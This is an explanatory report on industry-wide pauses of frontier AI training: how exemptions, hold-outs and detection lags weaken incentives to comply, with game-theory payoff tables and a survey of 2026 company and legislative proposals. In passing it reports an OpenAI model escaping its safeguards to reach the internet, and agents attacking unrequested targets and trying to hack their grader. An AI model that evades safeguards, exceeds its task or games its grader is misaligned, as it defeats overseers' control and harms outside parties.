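# Exemptions and defection incentives in industry-wide pauses on frontier AI training

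## What would a pause on frontier AI training stop, and what is an exemption from it?

In an industry-wide pause on frontier AI training, all the companies that build frontier models would halt a defined kind of training for a time. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, and their builders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Supporters want a pause so that work on safety and oversight can catch up with what the models can do. As of early December 2026, no such pause is in force, but individual companies have halted some of their own training for weeks at a time, and a few of their leaders have proposed common limits. Nearly every version of the idea includes an exemption, which is permission for someone to continue some work during the pause. An exemption changes every other company's reasons for holding back.

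### How a company makes a frontier model

Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The developer trains a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next fragment of text or code across an enormous body of data. After each batch, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the next predictions slightly better. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. The resulting model predicts text very well but does not yet reliably answer questions or finish tasks.

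In post-training, which follows pretraining, the developer finetunes the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regards these techniques as ways of bringing out what the model has already learned in pretraining, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

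The company then uses the model internally, often before any customer sees it. This stage used to matter little for safety, but it matters now because staff use the newest model to build the next one. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Finally, the company releases the model by selling access to it or, with an open-weight model, by publishing its weights for anyone to download.

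A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model, which includes pretraining and reinforcement learning but not internal use or release. So a pause on "training", read strictly, leaves a company free to use and sell whatever it has already built, unless the drafters explicitly include internal use and release. They can include them because a company can hold back each stage separately, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, delayed the full internal deployment of another model, paused the general release of new frontier models, and set a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve its successors.

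How much a pause would stop depends heavily on which stage of training it covers. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that the figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and concluded that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training. If that is right, a ban on larger or better pretraining runs over the same period would not have prevented most of that progress. The conclusion is uncertain because OpenAI measured on a small amount of data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide up text. Pretraining has also been improving again since GPT-5.3, and Pachocki considers it the best guide to how AI is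 advancing. A pretraining pause would therefore stop more progress at the end of 2026 than it would have in 2024, though companies could still run reinforcement learning on the models they already had.

### Pausing, pacing, and who gives the order

A pause is a temporary halt to a defined kind of training, and a moratorium is a pause that governments impose or companies formally agree to. Pacing means slowing the development of capabilities, through waiting periods or limits, without halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same distinction in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, saying that progress would stay rapid but be slower than it could be.

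Journalists use the words more loosely. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, describes the wait as a "pause". A company could keep training during the wait, so "pacing" is the better word. The line between pausing and pacing is also blurred in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but also announced the six-week delay in pretraining, which is a small pause in the ordinary sense, limited to one company and one stage.

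Anthropic's delay was voluntary, as was OpenAI's halt in September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI said the halt put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. A company that pauses voluntarily sets its own terms, can end the pause when it likes, and chooses its own exceptions. For example, Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during its delay. Amodei acknowledged in his notes that this will win back some of the lost time, though by no means all of it, UA.News reports.

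Companies can also make voluntary promises to one another, which no authority can enforce. In a regulated pause, a legislature or an agency forbids the training, decides who is exempt and can punish a breach. Amodei, quoted by Ya Libnan, argues for legislation because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

Neither kind of pause exists across the industry. The nearest thing is a voluntary accord on safety controls, which leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Officials met six signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a deadline of the end of December for an external auditor, and the end of January 2027 for minimum internal controls and a board committee to review compliance. None of these measures limits training. In November, Pachocki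 had proposed that developers agree not to cross a capability limit until monitoring improves, but Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) noted that he announced neither an agreement between companies nor a rule in force. All the direct evidence about AI companies under a pause thus comes from single companies that stopped voluntarily, and there is none yet on whether a company would keep to a pause that also bound its rivals.

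### Why companies hesitate to stop alone

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The blogger thezvi reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* when it had 1,224 signatures. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

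The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Support was uneven. According to a count that thezvi relayed, which took headcounts from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of the staff of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously missing. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he preferred a plan to a panic, The Decoder reports, although he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good.

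The signatories did agree on the problem. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of people who each choose sensibly and all end up worse off. A company may prefer a world in which everyone pauses to one in which everyone trains. But if the others pause, the company can train anyway, take the lead, and still enjoy much of the safety that their restraint provides. If the others train, a company that pauses alone would fall behind and make the world only slightly safer. Training looks better in both cases, and every company can reason the same way, so they all train even though they would all rather have paused together. Business Standard quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

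That is too strong if taken literally, because Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some work unilaterally within months of the statement. Anthropic also benefited from stopping. The Straits Times reports that it moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems during the delay. But a company loses much less by stopping for weeks than for a year, and it can recover from a lost month. The dilemma is strongest when a pause is long enough for a rival that ignores it to take a clear lead.

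### Five companies under one pause

Suppose only five companies, Aspen, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, can build frontier models. All but Dogwood agree to do no pretraining above a certain size for a year, except to finish runs already under way.

- Aspen had a large run planned and cancels it.
- Birch started a run the month before and carries on under the clause.
- Cedar secretly trains a new model in data centres that it rents under another name.
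- Dogwood never joined and trains as before.
- Elm keeps to the agreement, but it had no large run planned that year.

Birch has an exemption, which is permission to do what the pause otherwise forbids, either written into the pause or granted under it. Cedar is defecting, which means doing what the pause forbids without an exemption, whether secretly or openly. Dogwood is a hold-out, which means it never promised to pause, so it is neither exempt nor in breach.

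To free-ride is to enjoy the safety that others' restraint brings without giving anything up, whether or not one breaks a rule. Cedar and Dogwood both free-ride, and so does Birch for as long as its run lasts. Elm also gives nothing up, though it has done nothing wrong. Only Aspen has given something up for the pause.

Three of Aspen's rivals will have new models at the end of the year, and its customers will not much care which of the three had permission to train them. Aspen's remedy is different for each rival. It can accuse Cedar of a breach if it finds out. It can try to persuade Dogwood to join the pause, or ask a government to compel it to. It has no grounds for complaint against Birch because it agreed to Birch's exemption, and its obvious move is to ask for its own exemption at the next negotiation.

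### What an exemption can turn on

Birch's exemption depended on a date. Others depend on who is training, what the training is for, what a rival has done, what an official decides, or how the drafters defined the forbidden activity. The examples below are invented, and the last column gives one way a company might arrange to qualify for each exemption.

| What it turns on | Example | How a company might come within it |
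|---|---|---|
| The actor | Small firms, or the military, may go on training | Set up a small affiliate, or train under a military contract |
| The activity | Anyone may train models for safety research | Describe an ordinary run as safety research |
| The date | A company may finish a run that it began before the pause | Start a run early |
| A triggering event | All parties may resume if one of them resumes | Point to signs that a rival has resumed |
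| A case-by-case waiver | A regulator may approve a particular run | Persuade the regulator |
| A definition or threshold | The pause covers only runs above a set size | Stay just below the line, or shift effort to a stage that the rule ignores |

An exemption that takes effect when a specified event occurs is commonly called an escape clause. Unlike other exemptions, it can release every party at once, so the whole pause could end if a single developer resumed training or was mistakenly reported to have done so.

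The threshold doesn't quite fit in the table, because a company that trains below it is outside the rule's scope and needs no permission. The commercial result is still the same as with an exemption, because one kind of training continues while another stops. The threshold is usually a limit on compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. It could also be set on perplexity, but thezvi objects that perplexity measures only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture". A company at a perplexity limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning without crossing it.

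Exemptions for small firms already have support. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, attacked Amodei's legislative plan, arguing that large companies can afford its fixed costs but the makers of small custom models cannot. According to Ya Libnan, safety advocates have long replied that small models also carry risks, especially those that anyone can download and alter. This dispute was about audits and assessments, but much the same arguments would apply to a pause.

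Press reports also use "exemption" to mean an antitrust exemption, which is legal permission for competitors to make an agreement that competition law might otherwise prohibit. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and an agreement to stop training could violate it. The limited exemptions that Amodei wants for cooperation on safety, as reported in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, are of this kind. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, attacked the idea in the Los Angeles Times as an "antitrust waiver". In the invented case, an antitrust exemption would allow Aspen, Birch, Cedar and Elm to promise one another that they will stop, whereas Birch's exemption from the pause allows it to keep training. If a legislature ordered the halt itself, the companies would need no agreement and therefore no antitrust exemption,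 but Birch would still have good reason to lobby for permission to finish its run.

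## What limits have AI companies and lawmakers adopted or proposed, and what do they leave out?

The first widely noticed proposal for an industry-wide pause came in March 2023, and no leading company adopted it. Companies have since set themselves much narrower limits, each of which allows a good deal of work to continue.

### The 2023 proposals

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. They did not ask for a halt to AI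 development in general, so companies could have kept selling their existing models, making them safer, and training new ones up to GPT-4's level.

Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter's terms would have permitted much of xAI's early work, because its first model, Grok-1, was weaker than GPT-4 on xAI's own published tests. A limit set at the level of the best existing model stops the leader at once, while everyone behind can keep training until they catch up. Although the letter contained no exemption for newcomers, OpenAI would have given up six months of progress and a newcomer would have given up very little.

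Amodei argued in September 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers had little misbehaviour to study. His argument addresses what a pause would have achieved, but it doesn't explain why no company stopped. Competitive pressure would have been enough reason to keep training.

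Later in 2023, *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if a model fails. The developer of that model would pause certain research and development, and the other developers, once notified, would pause related work. They would study the capability, put safeguards in place, and resume only when they reached set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions: a voluntary one that relies on public pressure, an agreement among developers, an arrangement with a shared auditor, and a legal requirement. They considered antitrust law a serious obstacle.

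Much would depend on what counts as "related" work, because all other work would continue. If one company's model turned out to be dangerously good at breaking into computers, a rival might stop training its own models on hacking tasks but continue a large pretraining run, which would probably improve its model's hacking along with its other skills. Someone would have to decide whether that run was related, and the rival would have an incentive to argue that it wasn't.

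### June to September 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development. Scientific American reports that the company cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said the leading laboratories would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. But a company that sincerely wanted to escape the prisoner's dilemma would also offer to stop only if the others did, so the condition alone is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives.

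OpenAI began that summer by suspending staff access to a model trained for long tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the model had failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company restored limited access after it had written new tests, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and given users more control.

The same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Neither measure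 covered pretraining or bound OpenAI's rivals.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access close to an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Evaluators don't slow training, though they could help verify that a company had slowed. Amodei gave no figures for the limits in his second step and warned that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

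He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment, which means making models behave as people intend. He also thought that coordinated pacing could give developers this time without them losing their commercial advantage. That holds only if the limits slow every serious competitor by about the same amount, because a company loses its advantage when a rival has an exemption.

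Later in September OpenAI paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model after training. The wording is ambiguous, though press reports described this as a pause in training. If "with tool-use" applies to the whole list, OpenAI could have continued pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and uses no tools. On either reading, the pause did not cover less capable models. OpenAI committed to resuming training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left the decision to OpenAI. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company attributed the pause to safety and security work.

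Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They agreed to auditors, internal controls and board committees and, according to Altman, as quoted by thezvi, to establish standards and best practices for safety. The Accord contains no common limits, but Altman hopes to use the promise of standards to open a discussion of them.

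### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Developers would agree on a first limit, train up to it, and then stop until they reached a specified safety milestone. His example of a milestone, reported in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out while working towards an answer. Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026) notes that he named neither a first limit nor a starting date.

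Pachocki published figures that suggest roughly where a limit might fall. On OpenAI's main dataset, which comes from its own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a later model began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. If the company uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely next fragments of text. That number falls to 2.1 at a score of 0.76 and to 2.0 at 0.69. Small differences in the score may therefore separate models with very different abilities, so companies negotiating a limit would have reason to argue over hundredths of a point.

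Pachocki did not propose any exemptions. In a follow-up essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for the standards to apply evenly to all laboratories, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. But the same limit can affect companies differently, as the one in the 2023 letter would have. If the first limit were 0.70, a leader at 0.72 would soon have to stop, while a rival at 0.85 could keep training until it reached the same point. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no comparable figures are available from other laboratories, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was offering to stop first or asking a competitor to.

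The limit would leave out gains from reinforcement learning unless the "other measurements" captured them, but it would cover some progress that a compute threshold misses. A company that found a better training method could build a stronger model without exceeding a compute threshold, but the model's perplexity would fall. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in a post that thezvi reproduced that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

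Altman and Brockman added that society should limit how much smarter than people AI systems become, and that developers should be able to raise the limit as safety improves and human abilities grow. They wanted the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They proposed no verifier or penalty, Diario TI points out, and gave governments no specific role. By their own reasoning, this is a serious omission. They complained that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and an agreement that nobody checks would leave it in the same position.

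### Anthropic's delay and waiting periods

Amodei's second essay, also published on 30 November, described limits Anthropic had already adopted and limits he wanted Congress to impose on everyone. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining from November to January. Amodei attributed the delay to a decision to require better security and alignment for the next model, and denied that any incident had prompted it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance teams, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Anthropic also began training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, which makes the models' weights harder to steal.

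Smaller-scale research and business continue while the large run is on hold. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. It has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends, and Amodei has promised to extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. The Tech Trenches blogger objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see the run begin. But he believed that Anthropic had moved something, because it disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus is fairly good evidence that the delay is real,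 but it can't show how much progress Anthropic gave up, which depends on what the staff and computers did in the meantime.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because, WPXI reports, American companies usually lead one another by a few months at most and lead Chinese developers by no more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out. This is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost the company little, because they could have read about it in October and index funds had to buy the shares that day.

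Anthropic's 14-day wait limits how the company uses new models. For two weeks after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and researchers can continue capabilities research themselves or with older models. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. The exemption is sensible, because a new model may be the best tool for finding its own flaws, and the wait exists partly so that people can study the model before it helps to build another. But the company itself decides which projects count as safety work, as the Tech Trenches blogger complained. A better method for training a model to follow instructions, for example, could make it both safer and more useful.

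Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next two models 48 days later. If a company finished a frontier model every 48 days, it could use its newest model for research about 70% of the time under a 14-day wait like Anthropic's. Under a wait of 60 days or more, it would always finish a newer model before it could use the last one. It could continue its research without stopping, but only with models at least one behind its newest.

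Besides imposing a wait, the proposed law would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and companies would have to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei also wants the law to block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. This is close to Pachocki's idea, and Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. The main difference, as Diario TI observes, is that OpenAI would leave the decision to an agreement among laboratories, while Anthropic would put it into law.

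### The case for a full pause

Amodei called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" because, he said, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the worry about authoritarian states seems to assume that American companies would pause and China would not. He thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and that the United States has ways to manage the problem. He also found no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build such systems safely, or would notice in time if it couldn't. He wants Amodei to answer directly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties.

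Amodei's essay supports two readings of why he objects to a pause, and the difference matters a great deal for exemptions. If his main concern is that China would be a large hold-out, a pause that China verifiably joined would meet his objection. If he would oppose even a universal pause because of the benefits it would delay, no change in who takes part could persuade him.

Some lawmakers want to go further than a pause. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In response to Amodei's essay, Casar wrote that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and mentioned no exemptions. Such a ban would allow any training that stayed below the forbidden level, so its effect would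 depend on how the law defined that level and whether developers could tell, before or during a run, that a model was about to cross it.

### The limits and their exemptions

| Limit | Whom it binds | What it stops | What may continue | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | No one, as no leading developer adopted it | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training up to GPT-4's level; safety research; sales | At least six months pass |
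| *Coordinated Pausing*, 2023 | Developers that join, or all of them if the law requires it | Work related to a dangerous capability, after a model fails a test | Unrelated work | Developers reach safety thresholds |
| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | OpenAI | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models | Pretraining | Two weeks pass; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
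| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and inference with tools, for its most capable models | Work on less capable models; possibly pretraining | OpenAI is confident in its added safeguards |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six signatories, voluntarily | No training | All training | Not applicable |
| Pachocki's common limits, November 2026 | Developers that agree; none has been reported | Going past a shared capability limit, not yet named | Training up to the limit; gains that the chosen measures miss | Developers reach a monitoring milestone |
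| Anthropic's pretraining delay, announced November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research; sales of existing models | Anthropic is satisfied, in January at the earliest |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | Alignment, security and safety work; research with older models | 14 days pass |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait, November 2026 | All frontier developers, if Congress acts | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors | Training; research with older models | 60 to 90 days pass, unless an agency extends the wait |
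| Sanders and Casar's proposed ban, 2026 | Developers under US law, if Congress acts | "Superintelligent" AI | Less capable AI; Casar mentioned no exemptions in his reply to Amodei | Nothing, as the ban is permanent |

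## How does exempting one company change the incentives of the others?

An exemption makes the pause worth less to every company still bound by it, so each has less to lose by breaking it. A model with five companies shows how quickly this can undo a pause. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured what a pause would be worth to OpenAI or Google, but the model does show which quantities matter and whether increasing each one strengthens or weakens the incentive to break the pause.

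### What each company gains and loses

This time, Aspen, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm are identical, and all five have joined the pause. In each period, say a quarter of a year, every company either pauses or trains. If k companies pause, each of them receives 2k − 5 − (5 − k) for that period, and each company that trains receives 2k.

The term 2k is shared safety. Each company that pauses makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 2 to each of the five companies, including those that train. The 5 is the progress and sales that a company gives up by pausing, even if no rival trains. The last term, 5 − k, is what a pausing company loses to rivals in customers, staff and technical lead, at 1 for each company still training. If all five train, each receives 0, so a company with a negative payoff would be better off with no pause.

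| Companies pausing | Payoff to each that pauses | Payoff to each that trains | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | – | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | −7 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

These payoffs put the companies in a prisoner's dilemma. If its four rivals pause, a company gets 8 by training and 5 by pausing. If they all train, it gets 0 by training and −7 by pausing. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) studies payoffs of this form for countries deciding whether to join a treaty, and one of its numerical examples uses the same coefficients.

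### How patient the companies have to be

If the companies chose only once whether to train, they would all train. But they choose again every period, so each can respond to what the others did before. Suppose they agree to pause as long as every company without an exemption has paused, and to resume training permanently after a single breach. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger.

Whether a company keeps to the agreement depends on three payoffs and on how much less it values later payoffs than present ones. The company receives R each period while it complies, T in the period when it breaks the pause and the others have not yet reacted, and P each period once the pause has collapsed. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it places now on receiving 1 in the next period. If δ is 0.9, a payoff loses a tenth of its value for each period of waiting.

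A company that complies for ever receives R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A company that breaches receives T once and P from then on, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest weight a company can put on future payoffs and still find it worthwhile to keep to the pause. A study by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization applies the same condition to environmental treaties.

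With no exemptions, each company receives 5 if all five pause (R) and 0 if none do (P). A company that breaches while the other four pause receives 8. The critical discount factor is therefore (8 − 5)/(8 − 0), or 0.375.

If Birch is exempt, the four remaining members each receive 2. If Cedar then breaches, only three companies are left pausing, so Cedar receives 6. The critical discount factor becomes (6 − 2)/(6 − 0), or 0.667. If Dogwood is exempt as well, the three remaining members each receive −1, so they would be better off if the pause had never begun. A member that breaches receives 4. The formula gives a critical discount factor of 5/4, and since δ can't exceed 1, the pause can't be sustained however patient the members are.

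Each exemption weakens the pause in two ways. When Birch trains, Cedar loses 2 in shared safety and 1 in lost ground, so the pause, which a breach would end, is worth 2 to Cedar instead of 5. Cedar's immediate gain from breaching also rises from 3 to 4, because by training it would stop losing ground to Birch. In this example, the fall in the pause's value weakens Cedar's incentive to comply more than the rise in its gain from breaching does. Birch receives 8 instead of 5, which gives every company a reason to want the exemption for itself. A company that never joined the pause would have the same effect on the others' payoffs.

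A temporary exemption does much less harm. If Birch may train for one period to finish a run and must then pause, the others can expect to receive 5 again, and the critical discount factor is 0.444. If Birch may train for two periods, the factor is 0.528. These figures assume that Birch does stop. If its rivals expect it to win an extension each time, they should treat the exemption as permanent.

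None of these thresholds looks hard to meet if δ reflects only interest rates. A critical discount factor of 0.667 corresponds to an interest rate of 50% per period, far more than any large company faces each quarter. But δ also depends on the chance that the pause lasts another period. A company that discounts a quarter's wait at 0.95 and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the pause will end in any quarter has an effective δ of about 0.71, which is just high enough for it to tolerate one permanent exemption.

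### When a breach goes unnoticed

So far the others have reacted in the period after a breach. If they take m periods to notice, the breaching company receives T in each of those periods and P afterwards. Complying is then worthwhile when R ≥ (1 − δᵐ)T + δᵐP, which rearranges to

δᵐ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

This is the earlier condition with δᵐ in place of δ. With one exemption and a two-period delay, δ² must be at least 0.667, so δ must be at least 0.816. The company with an effective δ of 0.71 would now breach.

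| Exempt companies | R | T | Lowest δ if others notice after 1 period | After 2 periods | After 4 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 0.375 | 0.612 | 0.783 |
| One | 2 | 6 | 0.667 | 0.816 | 0.904 |
| Two | −1 | 4 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

On these numbers, a universal pause with a two-period detection delay is easier to sustain than a pause with one exemption and immediate detection, so even perfect inspection would not make up for the exemption. An exemption may also lengthen the delay, if inspectors find it harder to spot forbidden training when some training is legal. The exemption would then raise the threshold both directly and by slowing detection.

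*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same problem in a more detailed model of AI companies. Two companies each choose a speed of development from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays at or below the level safety research has reached. Once it goes beyond that level, both companies face a risk of disaster that would permanently end both their profits. They can avoid the danger by pacing, which means moving forward together at speed g.

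A company can hide its newest models until it deploys them. If its rival sees them only after a lag L, the company can race unseen and build a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival responds. When g is one half and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of development at full speed. The rival can then race too, but the lead remains. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is low, the companies won't pace even with a very short lag. When the risk is moderate, they can pace only if the lag is below a certain length, and when it is high enough, they can pace with any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing what a company has built before deployment.

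### Would the others carry out the threat?

A grim trigger also hurts the companies that carry it out. Suppose Cedar breaks a universal pause for one period and then apologises. The other four each receive 0 for ever if they carry out their threat, but 5 if they forgive Cedar and resume the pause. They are free to talk, so they would probably forgive Cedar, and Cedar can predict this before it breaches.

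For this reason Barrett looks for punishments that the punishers would still want to carry out after discussing them among themselves. In the one he proposes, the country that cheated has to cooperate alone for as long as it cheated, while the others stop cooperating. In the AI pause, Cedar would have to pause alone for a period while its rivals trained. Each rival would receive 2 in that period because of Cedar's pause. That is better than 0 but less than the 5 each could have by forgiving Cedar at once, so they would let Cedar off. Barrett shows that with these coefficients at most four players can sustain full cooperation through credible threats, however patient they are.

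If Birch is exempt, only four companies are party to the agreement, and each receives 2 while it holds. They would also receive 2 each while Cedar served its punishment, so they lose nothing by insisting on it. By this test, the pause can enforce itself with one exemption but not when it is universal. Cedar must also be patient enough to accept the punishment, which requires a δ of at least 0.778 because it loses 7 by pausing alone. The result is not encouraging, because it holds only because the exemption has made the pause so much less valuable that the remaining members no longer mind suspending it. It is also fragile, since they would prefer to forgive Cedar if the pause were worth even slightly more than 2 to them. Barrett finds more generally that large groups can sustain full cooperation only where there is little to gain from it.

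### Which companies would join

Grim triggers and apologies concern companies that have already joined the pause. A company can also stay out from the start, and economists who study cartels have worked out when it would do so.

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, modelled an industry in which some firms form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price, as OPEC does with oil. The remaining firms sell as much as they like at the higher price, so they earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had noticed this in the case of mergers, whose promoters, he wrote, receive from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation." One might expect every member to leave. But when a member leaves a small group, the price falls, and the leaver has to live with the lower price too.

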